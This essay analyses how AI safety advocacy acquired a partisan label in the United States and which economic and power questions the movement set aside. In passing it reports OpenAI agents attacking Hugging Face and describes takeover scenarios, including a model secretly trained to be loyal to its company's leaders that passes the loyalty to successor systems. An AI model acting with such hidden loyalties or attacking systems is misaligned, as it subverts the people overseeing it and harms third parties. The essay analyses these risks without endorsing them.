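Still, politeness probably wouldn't have spared Anthropic. It had opposed the moratorium that Sacks supported. Albergotti (2025) argues in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the two sides sincerely disagree about the technology. Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought that AI might learn to improve itself. An official who holds Sacks's view has reason to oppose Anthropic's proposals even if the company's executives vote Republican.

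The label also proved easy to put aside. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" during the Pentagon dispute, then said a month later that his administration would get along with it "just fine", according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, White House Patch Relationship As Mythos Shakes Up Status Quo*. Between the two remarks, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) attributes the change to models that had become too powerful for the White House to ignore, which suggests that Anthropic's usefulness mattered more than its politics.

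### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views.

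Critics quickly called the resignation a bought campaign. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) sets out the case made by Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center, and others. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, and three prominent AI safety advocates shared his announcement within 15 minutes. In 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of the AI safety community's work. Thayer concluded that this was the start of a public relations operation "to get support for Democrats". PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) grouped the warnings with climate change, COVID and George Floyd in a long series of supposed left-wing panics.

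The donor links are real. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks's view of the affair, adds that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A fund associated with him later recommended grants to groups whose staff shared Coxon's posts, including more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project. But the article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. People who work on the same problem tend to know each other and share each other's news, and a scholarship from four years earlier is weak evidence that somebody paid for a resignation.

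One part of the charge is harder to dismiss. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties. Pirate Wires didn't dispute his claims about the danger, but neither he nor the firm immediately responded to it. If the report is accurate, he could have avoided the damage by saying yes, since hiring help with interviews is ordinary and nonpartisan. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, which won't help anyone convince outsiders that AI safety and AI ethics are separate.

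Trump joined in on 14 September, claiming that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change (Hindustan Times, *'Will be bigger than internet'*). In another post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (NDTV Profit, *Trump's AI Message*). This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit. Trump and Sacks both considered the warnings suspect but disagreed on whether regulation would enrich or ruin the companies, so they probably opposed regulation first and looked for reasons afterwards.

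To find out who was spreading the attacks, Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged right after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups it funds. Johnston had searched for accounts that promoted these attacks, so his sample can't show how far they influenced everyone else. The sample also included critics with no known industry ties and a few on the left who consider the warnings industry hype.

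Officials also had electoral reasons to respond. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the midterms, according to sources in *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, a news agency report in The Straits Times. In this episode, opponents applied the partisan label, basing it mostly on the community's donors and contacts. Policy content mattered less because the critics were mainly interested in who had paid for the warning and who had shared it.

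### Did advocates follow their own rule?

Some people in the AI safety community think advocates brought the partisan label on themselves well before 2026. One of them, who lobbied Congress between 2022 and 2024, advised colleagues to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He complains that they ignored him and went to the Biden administration instead. An executive order has no sponsors from the other party, so he thinks it was careless to push for one without first getting some Republicans to endorse its contents publicly.

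He also thought there was too little to gain from the order. Under it, a company could have reported that a model was dangerous and then released it anyway. Real protection would have needed further laws, and going around Congress made those harder to pass.

The reply is that advocates have to work with whoever governs. Few people in 2023 expected Congress to pass a significant AI law soon, so executive action appealed to anyone who thought time was short. An advocate who will act only with both parties' support gives the party out of power a veto. The executive order may also have done more good than the lobbyist acknowledges, since a company that must report a danger has some reason to fix it first.

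Another participant in the same debate argued that Republicans turned against the idea because the administration adopted some of the technical measures advocates had proposed to it, not because the advocates lacked self-restraint. If that's right, it counts against premise 3, since these advocates did roughly what the abstention stance recommends. They kept quiet about immigration and taxes and presented the risk as a technical problem, but still got a party label.

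Advocates broke the rule about seeking support from both parties, which would have required more political work. They could have built on an outline for licensing the most powerful models, which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published in September 2023. Advocates could have asked Hawley or another Republican to welcome the reporting requirement before Biden signed it. They could also have asked the White House to issue it separately from the rules on discrimination, though the White House had its own reasons for presenting one programme and might have refused.

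The community's dependence on a few donors was a longer-standing weakness. Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to help elect Democrats, so critics can easily connect any group he funds with the party, even if everything it publishes is strictly neutral. Finding conservative donors would help, but a small organisation can't easily turn down its main source of income while it looks for them.

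### Republicans who reject the label

Plenty of conservatives still don't treat AI safety as a left-wing cause. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor of The American Conservative admits that he agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist whom he usually attacks. Klein had argued that the world depends on digital systems in which AI agents are not acting reliably. The editor considers this an established fact after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks it doesn't matter whether Amodei is "a weird guy", and he doesn't want left-wingers to be the only ones with solutions if the danger turns out to be real.

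His article is also evidence that the label was spreading. He wrote it because he saw a right-wing consensus forming against "AI doomerism", and the magazine's executive director and some regular contributors disagreed with him. He thinks this happened because Amodei's call for a slowdown after the attack led many conservatives to suspect a bid for regulatory capture, and the argument then became about Amodei.

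Republican politicians are divided too. Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Hawley and several other prominent Republicans have worried publicly about AI. Pigman reports that Republicans in Florida were fighting each other over AI legislation in early 2026. The lobbyist who criticised the community's reliance on Biden found that even in 2025, Republican congressional staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the administration's official position.

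That position has been hard to determine. The day after Trump's posts about a hoax, senior officials discussed AI safety risks with an Anthropic executive. Later that month, Trump's allies circulated a memo at the White House presenting Amodei as the face of effective altruism, a movement Anthropic says he doesn't identify with. Within days Trump had invited him to a private dinner, as Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026) recounts. Republicans looking to Trump for a cue could have found support for almost any view of Anthropic in those two weeks.

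Republican voters' views seem to have changed less than the rhetoric. In the AP-NORC poll, which came after the "hoax" posts, about half of them thought AI was moving too fast. Without an earlier poll with the same question, it's impossible to know whether Trump had lowered that figure.

### How much advocates could have controlled

Advocates could have prevented some of the damage with fairly little effort. They could have found a Republican to welcome the reporting rules in 2023, and Amodei could have kept his opinions of Trump to himself. Coxon could have been open about any help he received. Broader funding would have taken years but was possible. None of this would have stopped Google from releasing its image generator, or Horowitz and Sacks from opposing regulation, and Trump would still have had an election to fight in 2026.

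Better conduct would therefore probably have had more effect on how many people believed the label than on whether anyone applied it. That still matters, because readers like the editor at The American Conservative are willing to ignore personal attacks and consider the evidence, which is easier when the attacks have little basis. But *p* in the earlier comparison, the amount by which abstention lowers the chance of a party label, looks fairly small for silence on economic questions, because hardly any of the attacks in these episodes depended on an AI safety advocate having taken a position on taxes or welfare.

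Attention seems to have mattered more. Critics had been making most of these accusations for years, but the accusations became far more common in the week when Coxon's warning reached the whole country. One member of the community expects AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because voters will care about it more. He or she recommends passing useful bills quietly before then. Working quietly wouldn't help an advocate whose goal depends on public attention, such as a treaty, and she should expect people to try to label her partisan however carefully she behaves.

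## The economic and power questions that were set aside

The fourth premise of the argument for abstention is that advocates sacrifice little by avoiding these topics. If silence about economic questions does little to keep advocates from being identified with a party, as the episodes since 2023 suggest, then even a modest sacrifice would outweigh the benefit. Critics of abstention think the sacrifice has been large. They say avoiding politics led the AI safety community to neglect job loss, the concentration of power, the gradual loss of human influence and the harms AI already causes.

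The community may well have neglected these topics before 2025 for reasons other than political caution, such as believing that they were unimportant, hopeless or already being handled well by others.

### Jobs and the distribution of gains

If AI systems can do most paid work more cheaply than people, most people will lose their main source of income, and the owners of the systems will receive much of it instead. This worry is not partisan, and JD Vance tried to calm it in his Paris speech. The remedies sound partisan because most of them, including an automation tax and a universal basic income, move money through the government, and American parties have fought about that for generations.

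Before 2025, people who worked on existential risk mostly saw unemployment as a serious problem but not an existential one. Critch and Krueger (2020) explain why in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. An economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak for many people but would not yet threaten human survival. It would become a threat if automated companies also took over mining and manufacturing and could then trade with one another without human workers or customers. People would have no bargaining power left, and the companies' waste and resource use could make the planet unlivable without anyone having chosen that outcome.

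Critch and Krueger wanted mechanisms to keep humans economically relevant, but they gave economic displacement about one page in a document of more than a hundred, and all 29 of their research directions were for technical AI research. Political caution may not be the reason. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, so researchers had been reluctant to discuss the whole subject, including the parts unrelated to taxes.

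The best counterexample to the charge of neglect is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away a large share of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's total output. That was then roughly $850 billion a year, several times what any company had ever earned. Signing early would cost a company very little, because it would probably never reach the threshold, and if it did, it could easily afford to pay.

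So people at the centre of the existential risk field did work on who should get the money, and they chose a form that kept them out of party politics. The clause is a private contract, so it doesn't need a vote in a legislature or the support of any party. The Washington advocate could promote it without taking a position on the automation tax. That may have been part of its appeal, though a contract is also practical because it doesn't have to wait for Congress. But companies can decline to sign, and no major AI developer has adopted the clause.

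Grant records don't show how much money went to economic and power questions. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, put most of its AI grants under a single heading, "potential risks from advanced AI", which covered technical research, policy work and training for new researchers.

### Who would control the systems

A president who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of officers, officials and technicians to cooperate. Some will refuse, and others will obey so slowly that the plan fails. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the subject on LessWrong, argues that AI threatens this protection because AI agents could do the same jobs and be far more loyal. Workers would also lose their leverage over companies, since a dock strike would not disrupt shipping if machines unloaded the ships. And because a small number of people own most capital, they would control most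 AI labour.

A company or country with a long lead in AI research could gain even more power, especially if its systems began to improve themselves. The guide treats such a lead as adding to an existing problem, since automation would shift power towards owners and rulers even if several rivals kept pace with each other.

Questions about power sound partisan because people tend to raise them about the powerful groups they already distrust. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which comes from the AI ethics tradition, focuses less on whether ChatGPT is useful than on whether society benefits from OpenAI's unaccountable power and its link to Microsoft's monopoly. American readers will recognise the language of left-wing antitrust campaigns. Conservatives more often worry that officials and liberal executives could use AI to decide what people read.

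Shortly before the 2024 election, a speaker at an effective altruism conference in Boston suggested that disagreement over who should control AI could split the AI safety community. Some people mainly fear anarchy, in which AI lets any small group build a biological weapon, and they want central control. Others fear whoever would hold that control, and they prefer openness and decentralisation. He associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats, and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Elon Musk. One reader of the published talk objected that the American left had complained for years about the power of technology companies. The reader seems to be right, which makes concern about concentrated power more bipartisan than the speaker thought, although the parties disagree about whose power is worrying.

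The AI safety community studied these questions before 2025. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a research agenda for Oxford's Governance of AI Program. One of its three clusters, "AI politics", covered the dynamics between companies, governments, publics and researchers, and the agenda listed lasting totalitarian rule among the extreme risks. In its charter that year, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". But the community mostly didn't campaign on these issues. Asking Congress to break up a company makes far more enemies than studying how it might gain too much power.

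### Losing influence without a takeover

Writers on AI risk used to divide it into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse by people who intend harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, harm that arises from incentives, competition and institutions. They suggested asking whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a contest look more winner-take-all.

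GovAI's summary of the article *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives nuclear deterrence as one of its examples. If AI became very good at finding submarines, a country that relies on hidden submarines to retaliate would fear losing them in a surprise attack, so in a crisis it would feel pressure to strike first. War would become more likely even though the AI was working as designed and its owner might only have wanted to feel safer.

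In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained that the term "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Someone who had written about the term later decided that most failures mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and that keeping all three in mind was enough. The distinction is still useful for thinking about politics. Engineers can often fix an accident, and better security can prevent some misuse, but changing the incentives of companies or countries usually takes a law or a treaty.

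Gradual disempowerment is the most developed example of a structural risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The rest is that these systems have always needed people. American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Companies that want to make money therefore have to employ people and sell them things they want. No society has ever done without human labour, so people easily overlook how much this need protects them.

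AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, including the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. A company that insists on human decisions will then lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would speed up the replacement. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

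Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Rulers also have to worry about revolt, but with automated surveillance and police they could stop a protest before it grew.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and increasingly talk to each other, they could keep a harmful idea going however much it hurt people.

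Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people could use one of these systems to fix the others, for instance by voting to make the government tax AI companies and share out the money. First, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and if they win, they'll have more to spend next time. Second, redistribution makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. If the government later cut the payments, people without jobs couldn't threaten to strike.

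These losses could eventually become irreversible. People might be comfortable but unable to influence anything important, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. The second outcome could end in extinction. Either could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power, so making every system obey its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

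Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively, but they regard such limits as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The tax, for example, would give people money and slow their replacement, but it would also make the government depend on AI profits, which is one of the dangers the paper describes.

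Two historical cases are somewhat reassuring. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments in rich democracies treat them fairly well. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether voting rights would survive if citizens had no economic or military leverage, which no country has tested.

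Proposals to tax AI companies and limit their lobbying sound left-wing, while the fear that citizens will depend on government payments is an old conservative one. An advocate who didn't start with the tax could probably find listeners in both parties.

Kulveit and colleagues list many forerunners of their idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 about slow evolutionary change eroding human potential or values, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander described self-sufficient sectors of automated companies in 2016. Paul Christiano predicted in 2019 that AI would get better at pursuing whatever people can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result. Prominent people in the community were therefore familiar with the idea, but Kulveit and colleagues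 say that misuse and abrupt takeover motivated most of the work on existential risk, both technical research and governance.

### The distance from AI ethics

The present harms that AI ethics researchers study sound left-wing in the United States because many of them concern race, sex and the treatment of workers.

People in AI safety gave these harms little direct attention, and they got on badly with people in AI ethics. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers had struggled to get funding, and some had lost jobs for raising problems at companies that now invest heavily in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They thought that talk of extinction was drawing money and attention away from people whom AI was already hurting, though people in AI safety dispute that the funding was so unequal. Some people in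 AI safety thought it was futile to work only on present harms when a much larger disaster threatened.

AI safety people made this worse by going to ethics conferences and asking researchers there, very directly, why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may be ordinary among rationalists, but the researchers felt interrogated.

Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI could kill everyone will naturally work on that before biased loan decisions, whatever the politics, so hardly any of this looks like fear of upsetting Republicans. But fear of a left-wing label may have prevented the safety and ethics camps from cooperating where they agreed, for example on independent audits. Effective altruists did advise safety groups not to merge with the ethics movement.

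The separation was never complete. Critch and Krueger argued that fairness and accountability could become matters of survival once AI systems were powerful enough, and they hoped this overlap would lead to collaboration. In 2023, people from both sides met informally at conferences in each field. Around the release of GPT-4 that spring, one effective altruist argued that whether AI systems were stupid or superintelligent, the two movements had the same opponent, a handful of AI companies that answered to nobody.

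### Did fear of politics cause the neglect?

Critch argued in detail in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, that aversion to politics was partly to blame. He wanted more work on situations where many people and many AI systems have conflicting interests. He had found it much harder to convince LessWrong readers of this than to convince other conscientious AI researchers, and he thought the community had a systematic bias against thinking about power.

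Critch counted 32 highly rated LessWrong posts that cited *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He knew the essay doesn't tell readers to be apolitical, but a reader who doubts she can stay reasonable about politics may avoid it and get worse at it for lack of practice. The community may also have attracted people who already disliked politics. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which they disagreed with friends or colleagues.

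Some of the silence was deliberate. For a time, influential rationalists, occasionally including Critch, avoided discussing whose interests AI would serve because the discussion might push companies and governments into fighting over AI. Yudkowsky described having to defend a vague sense of common purpose every time somebody asked "Friendly to who?" These accounts are strong evidence because they come from people who took part. However, they feared a race or a war for control of AI, which had little to do with whether Republicans would keep listening.

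Critch also described a kind of immune response to questions about who gets to decide how safe AI should be. When he told fellow graduate students around 2010 to 2013 that AI could threaten humanity, they would ask such questions and the conversation would drift away from extinction, so he learned to resist them. By 2015 he thought the questions mattered for survival, but when he raised them with other people worried about existential risk, they resisted in the same way.

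Christiano replied in the comments that Critch had conflated thinking about how conflict arises, and how it might stop everyone from getting what they want, with working out how to shift power and towards whom. Christiano thought that the community did a lot of thinking about conflict but deliberately avoided trying to shift power, because he and others preferred plans from which everybody gains. He guessed that less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference, dealt with several AI systems interacting, compared with perhaps 10% to 20% of the community's own discussion. Critch agreed that the community did better than ordinary AI researchers, but his standard was the people who shape the future by gaining and using power, and he thought that the community mostly disdained their skills.

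Critch then explained how a norm against doing politics could also discourage thinking about it. In his account, many people in the community fear manipulation, so when someone acts to shift power, they feel manipulated and react with fear or disgust. To avoid that feeling, they stop asking which actions would shift power, and eventually stop thinking about how power works. Christiano agreed that people who dislike doing something may also dislike discussing it, but thought Critch hadn't shown that this had happened in the community. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the experience of one well-placed person.

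Belief in a sudden AI takeover explains much of the neglect of these questions, even if fear of politics played no part. If one AI system could seize control within days, wages beforehand would hardly matter. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in 2020, the respondents disagreed widely about which route to an AI catastrophe was most likely. Christiano thought a sudden takeover unlikely but still spent most of his time on technical alignment.

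Training probably mattered too. Many early researchers were mathematicians and computer scientists, who began with the simplest case, one AI system serving one person. Critch thought this was a sensible way to start, but that people clung to it while defending the field against ridicule. (The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.) Computer scientists are also reluctant to discuss power, presumably for reasons other than a LessWrong norm. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, researchers recall that past reviewers of such work said something like "don't name power", although the papers were empirical.

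It is also hard to know what to do about these problems. Critch noticed that people often deny a problem exists until somebody suggests a solution, and that this had happened with AI alignment for years. Gradual disempowerment is an extreme case, since "Gradual Disempowerment," the paper that describes it most fully, offers no plan for stopping it.

Finally, effective altruists look for problems that others neglect. Economists, trade unions and governments already worked on unemployment, and AI ethics researchers worked on bias, so an extra dollar or researcher seemed likely to do more good elsewhere. This reasoning makes sense for jobs and present harms but not for gradual disempowerment, which almost nobody outside the community was studying.

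### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes probably operated together, but each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What you would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Fear of a party label | People discussed these topics in private but left them out of public work |
| Dislike of politics in general | They also avoided political subjects that don't divide the parties |
| Belief in a sudden takeover | People who expected slow change worked on these topics much more |
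| Technical training | Social scientists in the same organisations took them up |
| No obvious way to make progress | Interest rose soon after someone proposed a concrete project |
| Others were already covering them | Most attention went to whatever outsiders ignored |

Open Philanthropy's grants suggest that it had no general dislike of politics. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security, a political subject that both parties care about. It also spent more than $100 million on American criminal justice reform, so it wasn't always afraid of left-wing associations. It may still have been more careful with AI, where it thought the stakes were higher.

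The researchers' academic training explains the omission better than the community's norms do. Dafoe was a political scientist who shared many funders and colleagues with the technical researchers, and his agenda included power and politics from the start. He also helped write the Windfall Clause. If the community's norms had ruled these topics out, we would expect his group to have avoided them too.

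Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, and by July researchers were holding a workshop in Vancouver about whether any good outcome is stable once AI can do all human work. The short gap suggests that people had been waiting for a clear statement of the problem. But AI systems were also improving quickly, and Donald Trump had just returned to office with several technology executives at his inauguration, so interest in power and jobs might have grown anyway.

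The most useful evidence would be private documents, such as old emails, internal strategy documents and rejected grant applications. If automation taxes and corporate power come up often in them, fear for the community's reputation probably kept those subjects out of public view. If the subjects rarely appear, people weren't thinking about them, either because they had other priorities or because avoiding the subjects in public had led them to stop thinking about them, as Critch believed. Interviews could help separate those two possibilities, though people may not remember accurately why they ignored something ten years ago.

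On present evidence, avoiding politics probably held back campaigning more than research. Research on the economic and power questions was thin mainly because people expected other dangers to matter more and lacked the training to study these. Ending the norm of silence would therefore not be enough to produce good work on them.

The Boston speaker wanted better work of this kind. He thought the community was influential enough to do serious damage, and that it was good at thinking about the distant future but bad at thinking about the next twenty years of politics. His own attempt shows how difficult this is for people without much practice, as he admitted. He blamed regulation for the European Union's economy growing more slowly than America's. A reader pointed out that the American economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the European one by about 35%, but that the American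 population grew by about 20% and the European by only 5%. Growth per person was about 29% in both.

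## Which political questions are part of the risk itself

How much an advocate loses by avoiding a subject such as taxes on AI companies or the ownership of computing power depends on how she expects AI to go wrong. AI safety researchers disagree widely about that, so they can't all avoid the same subjects.

### Load-bearing and hobby politics

The distinction between load-bearing and hobby politics comes from *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, which begins by conceding that keeping AI safety out of politics altogether would be stupid, because "AI safety is politics". Nobody can ask governments to control chip exports, make the world's richest companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals, and still claim to be outside politics. The paper argues that a movement that tried to stay out of politics would consist of people writing technical papers nobody reads.

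The essay counts licensing, treaties and control over computing power as load-bearing, and subjects such as immigration and San Francisco's housing as hobbies.

These examples settle the easy cases but don't provide a general test for which political questions are part of the risk. Very few positions would qualify if the test were that the safety goal is out of reach without them. Licensing might be unnecessary if a treaty capped computing power, and the treaty might be unnecessary if researchers solved alignment first. A test that only required a position to help would admit almost any position, including support for cheaper housing in San Francisco, which would let safety groups hire more researchers.

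One commenter on the essay said that many people in the movement think these causes are the same or share a "root cause", and mentioned all the talk about coordination. Someone who believes that can justify posting about nearly anything.

A more workable test is how much a policy would lower the chance of catastrophe, and whether a less divisive policy could lower it as much. Housing policy fails because its effect on AI risk is tiny. The automation tax might pass, but only for someone who thinks lost wages could lead to humans losing control of AI. Under this test, whether a political question is part of the risk is a matter of degree.

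### Seven hard cases

This table sorts seven disputed questions for two advocates. One expects an AI system to seize control suddenly, and the other expects gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their work. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be reversed.

| Question | Advocate who expects a sudden takeover | Advocate who expects gradual disempowerment |
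|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Load-bearing | Of some use |
| Developer liability | Load-bearing if small accidents come first | Of little use |
| Antitrust | Might oppose breaking up companies | Load-bearing |
| Taxation or public ownership of AI profits | Hobby | Load-bearing, but could backfire |
| Data centre limits | Load-bearing if construction doesn't move elsewhere | Load-bearing on the same condition |
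| Algorithmic bias | Mostly hobby | Load-bearing where people can't contest decisions |
| Housing policy | Hobby | Hobby |

Export controls limit who can buy the chips needed to train the most powerful models. This matters to someone who fears that any of several countries could build a system it can't control. The controls do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since American companies could still replace American workers. Both parties already support some controls, so discussing them carries little political risk. That could change if, as a commenter on the essay expected, AI safety divides nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right. A group that wants both chip controls against China and a treaty with China would then have to please both sides.

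Liability works through lawsuits. If a model helps someone sabotage a power station, the victims can sue the developer, which then has a reason to test its next model more carefully. This only works if the courts still function and the company can still pay after the harm, so liability helps against a takeover only if smaller failures come first. It does even less about gradual disempowerment, because a company that replaces its staff with AI usually hasn't done anything a court would punish.

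Some liability schemes might even speed up the loss of influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a corporate form for AI agents, as part of a plan to hold those agents liable, and considers the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, that governments could still use familiar policies against inequality, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. That may be right, but it leaves much of the safety problem to tax policy, which people who take the abstention stance usually avoid.

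The two advocates may want opposite antitrust policies. *Extreme power concentration* describes a future in which a company called Apex AI wants to merge with a rival, which would give it control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but a government council that runs on Apex's systems forecasts economic collapse and Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. Anyone who finds this believable will want to stop such mergers early.

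But an advocate who fears a takeover may prefer a few large companies to many small ones, because rivals in a race cut corners and a handful of companies can agree to a pause more easily. One argument the guide lists against working on concentrated power is that it could reduce other AI risks. A safety group that decides the antitrust question is part of the risk itself still has to choose a side, and its members might not agree.

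Data centre limits are simpler in theory, because less computing power means slower progress, which gives both advocates more time. But a local ban does little if the company builds in the next state, and the neighbours who want it may care about their electricity bills rather than AI. An advocate can support a national limit without adopting the neighbours' reasons.

Whether algorithmic bias is part of the risk depends largely on the specific complaint. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, opens one essay with Pratyusha Kalluri's advice to ask how AI shifts power, not whether it is good or fair. Engineers might completely correct a lending model that wrongly rejects Black applicants. But if every bank then used the corrected model and no employee could overrule it, applicants would have lost influence over an important part of their lives, even if the decisions were fair. Someone worried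 about gradual disempowerment should therefore care about the right of appeal. The original error is a serious injustice, but it would not obviously lead to humanity losing control of the future.

### Who owns the profits

Taxation is the political question whose relevance to the risk depends most on the threat model. It would do little to stop a sudden takeover, but it is one of the few proposed remedies if people lose influence because nobody needs their work.

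Some people close to AI safety already discuss how the wealth and power from AI are distributed. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for government to redistribute AI wealth, most obviously through progressive taxation (Fortune, 2026). A month later he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI (a separate Fortune article, 2026).

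The subject also doesn't always divide people by party. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes a fight in California over a proposed tax on billionaires, many of whom owe their fortunes to AI. Tom Steyer, then running for governor as a progressive, supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it. Both are Democrats, so an advocate who took either side would have annoyed some Democrats too.

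Some people who accept the general worry don't think it calls for action now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sceptic, argues that people could lose their wages and still control the economy, because some of them would own the capital and AI systems could invest it for them. It adds that if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could easily tax it at more than 50%. The sceptic expects wealth to become much more concentrated but doubts that humans as a whole would lose control, unless the AI systems were misaligned.

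Anyone who worries less about gradual disempowerment because AI could be taxed is assuming that supporters of the tax will win the political fight over it, and so has a reason to campaign for it. Taxing AI may also be harder than the sceptic supposes. Defenders of the original theory replied that machine income would be about as hard to tax as corporate income, since an AI system could blur the line between consumption and investment. They added that people who live on savings have more to lose from a single confiscation than people who can still earn a wage.

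The sceptic would also wait to act on gradual problems, because people will have time to understand them and better AI to help, whereas a coup or an AI takeover could happen too fast for anyone to respond. *Position* (2026) instead recommends that governments pass a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) before AI revenue removes their incentive to look after citizens.

The paper supports this with the example of oil-dependent countries, but overstates it by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are mostly fairly comfortable, but they can't vote their rulers out, which is closer to what the theory predicts. If the sceptic is right about timing, an advocate can wait until the problem appears to speak up about taxes, though on *Position*'s account the government may have no reason to listen by then.

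Public ownership makes the problem worse. A government that owned the AI companies could share out their profits, but it would depend even less on taxpayers, and the officials in charge would control the most powerful systems directly. An advocate who fears gradual disempowerment could reasonably oppose public ownership and support a tax. She might also want ordinary people to own shares in AI companies directly, so that their income didn't depend on an annual vote in Congress.

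### Is concentrated power a second cause?

The strongest objection to the essay came from a commenter who agrees that AI will kill everyone, but thinks it will most likely do so by first creating a dictatorship, which then turns into something worse. On this view, wariness of concentrated power is part of the same cause as preventing extinction, because the concentration is an early stage of the catastrophe.

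Some of the conditions that would let a misaligned AI system seize power would also let the people who control AI seize it. *Extreme power concentration* describes a plausible route in which a company's leaders train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, until systems throughout the army and the government share it. If the training went slightly wrong, those systems might end up loyal to nobody, and no soldiers or officials would be left in a position to refuse the systems' orders.

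The commenter also accuses people in AI safety of making dictatorship more likely by developing ways to align AI with its owners and proposing laws and treaties that would restrict it to a powerful few. This complaint has force even for someone who doubts the forecast of dictatorship. A licensing bill would determine who may build powerful AI, so an advocate who supports one has already taken a position on who should hold power. If she refuses to discuss concentration of power because it is political, she omits a side effect of her own proposal.

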